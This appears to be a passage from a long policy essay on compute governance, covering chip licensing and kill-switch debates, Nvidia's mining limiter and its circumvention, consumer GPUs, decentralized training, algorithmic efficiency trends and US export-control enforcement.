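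How strong the lock must be depends on the attacker. Ansari thinks signed firmware and similar existing techniques could in principle deal with companies that want to avoid fees or reports. Well-funded criminal or militant groups could attack some chips physically, so the lock has to make cheating cost them more than complying. A state could probably defeat any individual chip but would struggle to defeat thousands. It would gain more by planting a weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip from that production run would then have it.

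Ansari would accept "tamper-evident" chips, which show signs of an attack afterwards, as a defence against states. That standard is reasonable for a data centre that inspectors can visit, but it doesn't help with a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, because no inspector will see the signs of tampering. Export controls would therefore need a casing that disables the chip when somebody opens it. Petrie designed firmware licensing mainly for export controls, but the design includes no casing.

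The regulator's private key needs protection too, since anyone who stole it could issue licences for every chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. The manufacturer's key is just as sensitive, because a thief could use it to sign firmware that leaves out the licence check. To reduce reliance on one company, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes keeping the guarantee processor and the casing separate so that different parties can make them. It also suggests a certification process like the one for FIPS 140-3, a US security standard for hardware that stores secret keys.

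### Who could switch the chips off?

A regulator can shut down a company's chips by not renewing their licences. It might do so because the company was training a dangerous model, but a government could use the same power to win a trade dispute or punish a critic. Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, since few countries would want to depend on computers that another government could turn off.

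China has already raised this concern about chips that have no licence system. In the summer of 2025, after the US again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor (a hidden means of access), according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* adds that the regulator demanded documents about a backdoor that it claimed could serve as a remote kill switch. Nvidia denied that the backdoor existed. TRT World reports that the regulator has also questioned Nvidia over whether location features could give the US hidden access.

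Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered publicly in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He was probably addressing Washington as well as Beijing. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* carries a news report that the Chip Security Act, as introduced, left room for kill switches later. The July 2025 draft, at least, did not direct the Commerce Department to require them.

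Reber mainly argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that an attacker could also use. He lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the equipment that contains Nvidia chips. The danger to such equipment is a good reason to restrict licensing to AI accelerators in large data centres, but it doesn't rule out licensing there.

His precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Government agencies would have kept copies of the keys so they could listen in with legal authority. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the mere existence of government backdoors undermined users' confidence. The loss of confidence is more relevant to AI chips, since foreign customers may turn to Huawei if they believe Washington can disable an Nvidia chip. The technical comparison is weaker,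 because Clipper would have let officials hear private calls, whereas Petrie's licence gives the regulator no access to a customer's data. A thief with the regulator's key could switch chips on but not off, although an attack on the licence servers could stop renewals.

Nvidia also rejects comparisons with "find my phone" and remote-wipe features, because those are optional and controlled by the phone's owner. This distinction is fair, and it applies to any licence that a government requires. But Reber's objection to switches that work "without user knowledge and consent" does not apply to a system that customers know about when they buy the chip. Chip owners also already depend on Nvidia, since an H100 runs only firmware the company has signed.

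The FlexHEG proposal concedes that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". It proposes publishing the design so that anyone could look for hidden functions, and keeping the casing's self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A chip with an expired licence could still do some basic permitted work, perhaps in small clusters, which would limit the harm from a mistaken or malicious refusal.

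Sharing control among governments is difficult. If every government in a group has to sign each licence, any one of them can shut down the chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, no government can shut them down alone, but any of them can keep a dangerous project running. Requiring a majority avoids both problems, but a country that expected to be outvoted would have little reason to agree. Petrie adds that chipmakers shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they have a commercial interest in the decision, though they could distribute licences that a regulator had approved.

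Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a US lawmaker and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, planned a bill that would track exported chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, covers only the tracking. Infobae points out that if the Act passes, the government may learn that a chip is in the wrong country but will have no means of disabling it.

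On 12 November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. According to Newsroom America, it would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and each chip would have to pass a licence check before it could connect. Foster does not appear to have published a text, and the bill's effect will depend heavily on what "connect" means. A check only when a chip joins the internet would miss smuggled chips on an isolated network. A check at start-up, as in his earlier plan, would cover those too, but only if the chips already had firmware or hardware that enforced it.

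## Can consumer graphics cards be controlled?

Consumer GPUs, the graphics cards sold for personal computers and games, do the same kind of arithmetic as AI accelerators, yet almost every control described so far excludes them. That is reasonable for the largest training runs, since the reference run would take nearly 200,000 high-end cards. But many released models fit on one card, so the exclusion leaves a gap in control over people who only want to run a finished model.

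### How a gaming card differs from an AI accelerator

The RTX 4090 was Nvidia's fastest gaming card from October 2022 until the RTX 5090 replaced it in January 2025. The table uses Nvidia's published figures, except for the H100's price, which varies by order.

| | RTX 4090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24 GB | 80 GB |
| Peak 16-bit speed in training, per second | 165 trillion | 989 trillion |
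| TPP | about 5,285 | about 15,800 |
| Fastest link to other chips, per second | 64 GB | 900 GB |
| Power | 450 watts | 700 watts |
| Price | $1,599 at launch | roughly $25,000 to $40,000 |

The 4090 has a third of the H100's TPP but only a sixth of its speed in training. TPP is based on the card's speed in its fastest 16-bit mode, which also keeps running totals in 16 bits. Developers usually want 32-bit totals for training because rounding errors build up, but Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed when they keep totals in 32 bits. Nvidia's workstation card with the same chip design doesn't have this limit.

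Limited memory is a bigger handicap. During training, a chip has to store each weight, its latest correction and some running averages, which commonly take 16 bytes in all. A 4090 has room to train about 1.5 billion weights. Training a model with 72 billion weights would take 48 cards just to hold one copy of this data, and those cards would exchange data at a fourteenth of the H100's speed.

Gaming cards are also much harder to trace. Most H100s go through a few server makers to companies that spend millions at a time. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of desktop graphics cards a year, most of them weaker than the 4090. Ordinary shops sell these cards, and owners resell them without telling anyone. ITU's *AI Governance Day* says that proposals to regulate through cloud companies concentrate on large training runs because consumer cards are so widely available. People can train and run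 small models on hardware they already own, without a cloud company being able to see it.

### Where US export rules draw the line

The first US chip controls, in October 2022, did not affect gaming cards. They covered only chips that were very fast and had very fast links to other chips, and Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card lacked such links. Nvidia could keep selling accelerators to China by slowing their links, as it did with the H800.

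A year later BIS closed that gap, bringing the 4090 under the controls. Its revision, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the old test with simpler ones based on TPP and "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip.

BIS treats a chip differently depending on whether its maker designs or markets it for data centres. A data-centre chip falls under the main control at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its performance density is high. BIS controls a gaming card only if its TPP reaches 4,800, but a licence exception in BIS's *Part 740* lets an exporter send such a card to China after notifying BIS. The exception does not cover the most powerful data-centre chips. The notification must include a data sheet or similar document showing how the maker designed and marketed the product.

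This exception isn't much use to retailers, because BIS accepts only one end user per notification and doesn't allow a distributor to be a party to it. A company could buy 4090s for its own designers, but a retailer can't name its future customers. That probably explains why Nvidia made reduced versions for China. The RTX 4090 D, released in December 2023, had about 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700, which took it out of the controls. The RTX 5090 D followed in January 2025 with a TPP of about 4,750, compared with 6,700 for the full card. The 5090 D kept all 32 GB of the 5090's memory, so it could hold the same AI models.

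BIS amended the exception in April 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), and the November 2026 rule does not appear to have removed it. BIS often revises its chip rules, so exporters should check the current text.

A card's marketing is a fair guide to its main buyers, but it doesn't limit how they use the card. Nvidia's driver licence has prohibited the use of gaming cards in data centres since 2017, except for blockchain work. This restriction is contractual, and the cards work just as well in a data centre as in a home.

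### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried once, on a large scale, to stop people using gaming cards for a particular purpose. In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Ethereum miners earned coins by running one calculation repeatedly, as fast as their cards could manage. The RTX 3060, launched that February, detected this calculation and ran it at half speed. Nvidia also offered miners separate cards made only for mining.

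According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*, Nvidia promised a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware, and said owners would not be able to restore full mining speed by going back to an older driver.

They didn't need to, because within weeks Nvidia released a newer driver that removed the limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes Nvidia's explanation that the developer driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies.

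Nvidia then put an improved limiter on most of the range. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* recounts that NiceHash, a mining company, found a way to reach 70% of full speed in August 2021. In early May 2022 it reached full speed on every card with a limiter except two. Later that month it reached 90% on those two, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. The limiter therefore halved miners' speed at first and reduced it by 30% from August 2021, but after 15 months it had almost no effect. Ethereum abolished mining four months later.

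I think this is quite strong evidence against any lock on gaming cards that works by recognising forbidden work. NiceHash's unlock was ordinary mining software that ran with Nvidia's own drivers, so one company could remove the limit on millions of cards without anyone having to open them. Ethereum mining was also unusually easy to detect, because every miner had to perform the same calculation. AI training would be harder to detect, because developers can rearrange it in many ways and some of its arithmetic is the same as what games use to sharpen their images.

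The case is much weaker evidence against licences for AI accelerators. A licence that stops all work when it expires doesn't need to recognise particular workloads. Nvidia also had a commercial aim, and little reason to spend as much on the limiter as a government might spend on an export control. But a mistake like the one Nvidia made with its driver could also defeat a licence. Requiring signed software only keeps out other people's code, and Nvidia's own code switched the limiter off.

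The limit that makes cards run at half speed when they keep totals in 32-bit precision has lasted far better, and no public method of removing it appears to exist. It slows a basic operation for every user, whatever they are running. A government could ask for more limits of this kind, but they would also slow research and other legitimate computing, and they would do little to stop someone from running a model that has already been trained.

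### What one card can run

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single RTX 5090, then available for under $2,500, with the best models overall. Models that fit on the card could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. One of them, LG's EXAONE 4.0, scored 74% in July 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, when it was among the leading models. By July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 led with 87%.

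EXAONE 4.0 has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 GB at 16 bits each, twice the card's memory. Owners make the model fit by rounding each weight to 4 bits, which reduces it to 16 GB and usually makes it slightly less accurate. At that size it also fits on a 4090.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The comparison is also more than a year old. If the lag has stayed the same, a gaming card in December 2026 can run a model that matches the leading models of late 2025 or early 2026, including GPT-5. Open models of all sizes, most of them too big for one card, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

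Models on a home computer run without an account or an internet connection. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts them with models spread across a network of volunteers' computers, where a regulator could at least monitor the network. A model on a home computer has "no shared monitoring substrate at all", so governing the hardware is the only remaining option.

### Training on scattered machines

Training is much harder to do at home because the chips have to exchange updates constantly, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 would take about 5,000 years if the chips sent full updates at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

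Developers get round this, as they did with INTELLECT-1, by having each participant train its own copy of the model for a while and then send the others a compressed summary of the changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest known model trained this way over the internet, with 72 billion weights. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146 and spent about 70 seconds exchanging them. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1.

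The Covenant run weakens the case for keeping traffic outside an authorised pod below 1 gigabyte a second, because its participants trained the model with upload speeds about 70 times lower than that. The model also has seven times as many weights as the largest ones Ansari had in mind when he described the limits of scattered training.

Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight for each token (a short piece of text) that the model processes. Covenant-72B processed about 1.1 trillion tokens:

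6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The reference run is about 210 times larger. Covenant-72B answered 67% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That is slightly more than Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 from 2023. This was a good result for the method, but the model was about three years behind the frontier.

It also provides little evidence about gaming cards. An average of 17 participants contributed to each update, and the organisers expected every participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips. Export controls and cloud rules on accelerators could in principle cover nearly all of that hardware.

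The best evidence that gaming cards can be used to train AI models comes from Pluralis, a company that splits one model among many machines so that no single card has to hold it all. Its method cuts the data the machines exchange by a factor of up to 100. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion weights on thousands of assorted chips, including gaming hardware. The article, an opinion piece, claims that every major objection to training outside data centres has been overcome, "including feasibility, cost and scalability", but training a model with 8 billion weights can't establish scalability.

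Some kinds of training need less cooperation. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I* describes a contest in which people separately trained improvements to a 10-billion-weight model. The organisers adopted a new version only when it was measurably better, which happened 203 times in 70 days. Reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and learns from its scored answers, also suits scattered machines, because most of the work is running the model. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines contributed to INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model trained this way.

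In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in scattered training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but was still about 1,000 times smaller than the compute used at the frontier. If both trends continued, scattered runs would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that the developers of these runs can assemble enough chips this decade. None of the 2026 runs described here kept up with twentyfold growth.

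A fixed legal threshold is easier to reach than a moving frontier, though. If scattered training grew twentyfold a year, it would go from Covenant's size to 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two years. Epoch AI's more cautious estimate, based on past volunteer projects and the Bitcoin network, is that runs could be 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025. The reference run falls within that range.

### The reference run on gaming cards

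A 4090 running at 40% of its peak training speed performs about 66 trillion FLOP a second, or 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP over 90 days. The reference run would take about 195,000 cards. At the launch price, they would cost $312 million, probably less than half the price of 32,500 H100s.

If the consumer cards were all in one place, they alone would draw about 88 megawatts, nearly four times the 23 megawatts that the H100s would draw without the rest of their servers. A developer who chose consumer cards to avoid attention would have a more conspicuous building. If the cards were spread among 195,000 homes, each would use no more power than one in a gamer's computer, but making them work together would be difficult.

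Epoch AI cites an experiment in which training on eight machines with infrequent updates took about 1.5 times as much computing as training on one machine to reach the same result. Epoch AI extends this to a factor of six at 10,000 machines. By the same rule, the factor would be about 11 at 195,000 machines, and the run would last more than two and a half years instead of 90 days. This is a very long extrapolation from eight machines, and it relies on the generous assumption that each card could hold the whole model. Splitting the model as Pluralis does would solve the memory problem but require more frequent communication.

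For now, hundreds of thousands of home computers are not a practical substitute for a large data centre. A warehouse full of gaming cards is a more plausible substitute, but it is much easier to find.

### What a regulator could do

| Option | What it could catch | How to avoid it | Burden on ordinary owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of bulk purchases | A buyer who orders thousands of new cards | Small orders, shell companies, second-hand cards | Almost none |
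| Registration of large clusters | Thousands of cards in one place, wherever they came from | Spreading them over many sites | Almost none |
| Firmware locks | Forbidden work on locked cards | Older cards, altered software | Every new card could wrongly refuse or slow legitimate work |
| Registration of every owner | Cards whose owners comply | Unrecorded private sales | Everyone has to register |

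Cluster registration looks the most useful, because it depends on what someone has assembled rather than how they bought it. Some draft treaties take the same approach. A government could, for example, require anyone with more than 1,000 cards of the 4090's class to register. A cluster just below that size would need about 48 years for the reference run and almost two years to match the computing used in the final training of DeepSeek's V3, assuming no losses from slow links. Gamers, internet cafés and most university groups would not have to register, but some film studios and former cryptocurrency mines would, and officials would need to check what they were using the cards for.

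Power use would help enforce the rule, since 1,000 cards draw 450 kilowatts, although many ordinary factories and server rooms draw as much. Reports of bulk purchases could also provide leads. These reports would be weak on their own, because a buyer could get 195,000 cards through 1,950 orders of 100, but distributors might notice an unusual number of large orders.

Firmware locks would face the same problem as the mining limiter, but AI training would be harder to target than mining, and the millions of cards already in people's computers would stay unlocked. Registering every owner would be even less worthwhile, because officials would have to collect tens of millions of new records a year to find a few clusters, and each record would go out of date if the owner sold the card privately.

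### Privacy and ownership

A register of owners would show the government who has a capable computer at home, and a lock would let the manufacturer or the state decide what people may do with something they have paid for. Nvidia announced its mining limit before it sold the first affected card, but a government that imposed a lock by update would take a function away from existing owners, many of whom use their cards for photography, design or research.

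Supporters of compute governance can reply that only large clusters matter for frontier training. In 90 days, one 4090 would do about 1/195,000 of the computation in the reference run, so a regulator loses very little by ignoring its owner. I think this answers the objection as long as the law sets a clear lower limit and officials don't keep reducing it.

Control becomes difficult if scattered training keeps improving. Ansari describes the most sceptical position in the debate, the critic Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the infrastructure. Ansari himself accepts that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training physically.

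A regulator could begin with a run's organisers instead of the cards' owners, because organisers have to recruit participants, distribute the software and combine the updates. Covenant's organisers coordinated their run on a public blockchain, where researchers could count at least 70 participants, and all the updates passed through storage rented from one company, Cloudflare. A government could require the organisers of a large run to register, or order a storage company to stop serving the run. A secret group could avoid the public blockchain and use several storage companies, but that would make it harder to attract the hundreds of thousands of strangers it needed.

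None of this helps with a released model that runs on one card. The number of cards doesn't matter in that case, and monitoring what owners do with the model would mean monitoring private computers. If such a model is dangerous, the practical time to intervene is before its developer publishes the weights.

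## How long does a limit on compute hold as AI gets cheaper?

Stopping a dangerous model before its release is practical only while training it takes a cluster large enough to find. But developers need fewer FLOP each year to reach the same result, so a fixed limit gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. The main estimates of how fast the required compute falls range from a factor of about 3 a year to about 60.

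### How fast the required compute falls

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from each FLOP. It rises when researchers find better model designs, training methods or training data. If it triples every year, a result that needs 9 units of compute today will need 3 next year and 1 the year after.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard estimate. It uses more than 200 test results from language models of 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods. The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk text. It leaves out later phases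 such as reinforcement learning, which account for much recent progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single capability score for 179 models. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is the score, F is the training FLOP, k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To measure k, they needed groups of models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Only three groups had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series, and the average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the required compute fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This figure is fragile because k depends on just 12 models. LLaMA 2 alone gives 4 times a year and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

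The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Its researcher Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and a series of scores on an index of ten tests. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, to estimate how much the compute needed fell each year. The median across the scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted more was about 60-fold.

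The individual lines range from 2 times a year to almost 30,000. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that this spread makes the method unreliable, and that developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the tests. He also suspected that two unusual models were responsible for the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and the median stayed at 16, which Shah accepted. Shah also agrees that 3 times a year is too low for what Scher was measuring.

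That is catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed for a result falls after someone first achieves it. Followers know the result is possible and can often learn from the first model's outputs. Catch-up progress also matters most for a threshold, because a regulator needs to know when a model as capable as today's will take too little compute to be noticed. The 2024 figure is therefore probably too low for this purpose.

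Other evidence falls in between. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found that the compute that major developers needed for a fairly low score on one general test fell 50-fold in about two years, or about 7-fold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses that the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He thinks better data explains much of the gain, and warns that the evidence is "pretty shoddy", partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used.

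### What happens to a fixed threshold

If the compute needed for a result falls by the same factor every year, it falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀(yearly factor) years. The table applies this formula to a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the size of the reference run.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until it needs 10²⁵ FLOP | Time until it needs 10²⁴ FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days, one year from now |
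|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 10,800 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5,400 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 3,250 |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months | 2,000 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 540 |

Once matching today's model takes only 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could do it without going over the EU's threshold. A Chinese company could do it in about 13 months while staying below the November 2026 limit on rented chips.

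Cheaper chips add to the effect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) has computing per dollar growing by a factor of 1.37 a year. At that rate, and with efficiency growing by a factor of only 3 a year, the cost of a given result would fall by a factor of about 4.1 a year, or tenfold in under 20 months.

The largest training runs keep growing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator who wants to oversee only the most advanced developers therefore has to keep raising the threshold. One who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to keep lowering it, because training such a model takes less and less compute. Hooker, quoted by Ansari, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

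A lower threshold means more places to watch. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could support about 500 reference runs at once, or more than 5,000 runs a tenth of that size. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling sixfold a year, then in about six years one RTX 4090 could achieve with a year's work what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, provided the model fitted on the card. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

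Barnett, who also works at MIRI, expects that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would have to restrict some research as well as chips. Officials could regularly interview the fairly small number of people able to advance frontier AI. That would be much more intrusive than inspecting data centres, and it would achieve little if AI systems took over the research. Limiting researchers' chips may not be enough either, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

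### Ways under a limit on training

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. At that ratio, a student of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DistilBERT was very small by today's standards, so the ratio may be quite different for a leading model.

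Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of an existing teacher model, so it helps developers who are catching up more than those in the lead. A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but officials would have to find out where the training data came from, which a cloud bill doesn't show. The teacher's developer is better placed to intervene because, unless it has published the weights, it can refuse suspicious bulk requests for outputs.

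Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, is another way to stay under the limit. According to Ansari, it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model, so adapting a released model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would add less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer can also improve results without adding any training FLOP by using more compute when the model answers. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before answering, and a program can request 100 answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* points out that efficiency gains would erode a separate threshold for this compute in the same way, so it wouldn't hold for long.

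How much this loophole matters depends on what an answer costs. Scher cites research in which language models produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success, which many criminals could afford. Shah replies that costs do matter for the hardest tasks models can currently do. Barnett notes that a dangerous task requiring a very large amount of compute may be feasible only on big clusters that regulators already monitor. Controls on the supply of chips hold up better against this loophole than limits on training, because the same chips are used to train and run models.

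### What more chips still buy

Matching older models takes less and less compute, but surpassing the best ones still takes a lot. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 and attributed 80% to 90% of the leading models' performance to compute. Over that time, the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient. A country with few chips might therefore keep matching earlier models without ever taking the lead.

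Developers with the most chips may also gain the most from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models. The measured gains, combined with estimates from other research, came to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 estimate. Much of the difference seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the target got harder, so a developer confined to small clusters would miss much of it. However, the researchers extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸, and they mostly left out better data, which may help small models a great deal.

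The number of copies a developer can run also depends on its chips. If one copy needs 32 H100s, a developer can run 23 copies on the 757 H100s that fit under the November 2026 limit, and about 1,000 on the 32,500 used in the reference run. Running models also gets more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates a gain of about 3 times a year for open models, which would triple both numbers and leave the ratio between them unchanged. That ratio matters for dangers that grow with the number of copies, such as large-scale hacking, but not if one copy is enough to help somebody make a biological weapon.

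Automated research could weaken a limit on compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that if AI systems improved AI software faster and faster in a feedback loop, hardware limits would no longer prevent very powerful AI. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports evidence against such a loop, since the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that if new methods work only at large scale, progress would eventually stall without more compute. But researchers short of chips might look for methods that suit small training runs.

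### Chips from outside US control

A limit also weakens if developers can buy chips from a supplier that doesn't enforce it. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan) gives figures from the research firm IDC for shipments in China in the first half of 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44%. Four other Chinese suppliers, including Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, had a combined 19% of the market.

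These figures count chips, and Huawei's are much weaker than Nvidia's best. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal on paper to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's estimated output of 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an accelerator. About half of its 2026 chips probably use slower memory instead, and another third rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

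A 4% share is a severe disadvantage in competing at the frontier, but 880,000 H100-equivalents could in theory support 27 reference runs at once. The real number would be lower, because Huawei's software is less mature and half of its chips are designed for running models rather than training them. Even so, export controls are unlikely to stop a determined Chinese developer from completing one run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But they can limit how many runs of that size China can do and how much larger its runs can get.

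Some critics say that export controls speed up China's own chip industry. In Townhall, former congressman Todd Tiahrt points to a 1998 law on satellite exports as a precedent. That law led foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. Huawei's growth fits his argument, but Beijing also requires companies to seek approval before importing Nvidia chips, so Huawei would probably have gained customers even without the export controls. The controls also restrict Huawei's access to chipmaking machines and memory.

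### Buying time or holding permanently

A control meant to delay developers can work under any of these estimates, though perhaps not for long. Nvidia's output in 2026 is roughly 25 times Huawei's. A developer with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model after 2.9 years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, 1.8 years if it falls by a factor of 6, or 1.2 years if it falls by a factor of 16. It would catch up sooner if it got more chips, including rented or smuggled ones.

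A delay of one to three years is useful if a government has a plan for using the time, such as developing safety tests or negotiating an agreement. If Tiahrt is right about foreign suppliers, each delay makes the next one harder to achieve.

Whether a permanent control makes sense depends on what it is meant to prevent. If efficiency keeps improving, no fixed limit can keep a particular capability out of reach for good. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and probably restrict research. Keeping a rival's share of the world's compute small is a more realistic long-term aim. The rival would still have less advanced models and run fewer copies of them, unless automated research made chips matter much less. The leading countries would need to renew their advantage with each generation of chips, and that advantage wouldn't protect them from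 anything a single copy of an older model could do.

The two aims also call for action at different times. Barnett describes weak enforcement as reversible but continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government that might want a permanent limit would therefore have to start before it was sure it needed one.

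## Can national governments enforce the rules?

An advantage in computing power lasts only if the chips stay with their lawful users. The United States has been trying to ensure this the longest, and has restricted AI chip exports since October 2022. Its investigators have since uncovered several large smuggling schemes, but in the largest, servers worth at least half a billion dollars had allegedly reached China before officials intervened.

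### What BIS can do

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may export a controlled chip, to whom and on what conditions. It sets general rules, but it can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, as it did with Nvidia, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026).

Officers from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carry out end-use checks. They may visit a buyer before BIS grants a licence to see whether the business is genuine, or after delivery to see whether the goods are still there. They have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's cooperation.

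If BIS distrusts a foreign company, it can add the company to its Entity List. Anyone who wants to send the company American goods then needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. This cuts off new chips and makes spare parts harder to get, but the company keeps the chips it has. Its owners may also be able to start again under another name.

BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, and it refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department. Conspiring to break the export controls carries up to 20 years in prison.

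The US "foreign direct product" rule extends American export controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment, including chips made in Taiwan. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American machines and design software. A company that ignores the rule risks losing the American supplies it needs to stay in business, even if no court in Taiwan or Malaysia enforces the rule.

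BIS is small for this job. Congress gave it about $191 million for 2025 and about $235 million for 2026, less than a tenth of what one front company allegedly spent on servers for buyers in China. BIS had fewer than 600 staff to oversee all American exports with both civilian and military uses. About a dozen of them were export control officers posted abroad, and one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to researchers at CNAS in 2025. BIS may have hired more staff since its budget rose.

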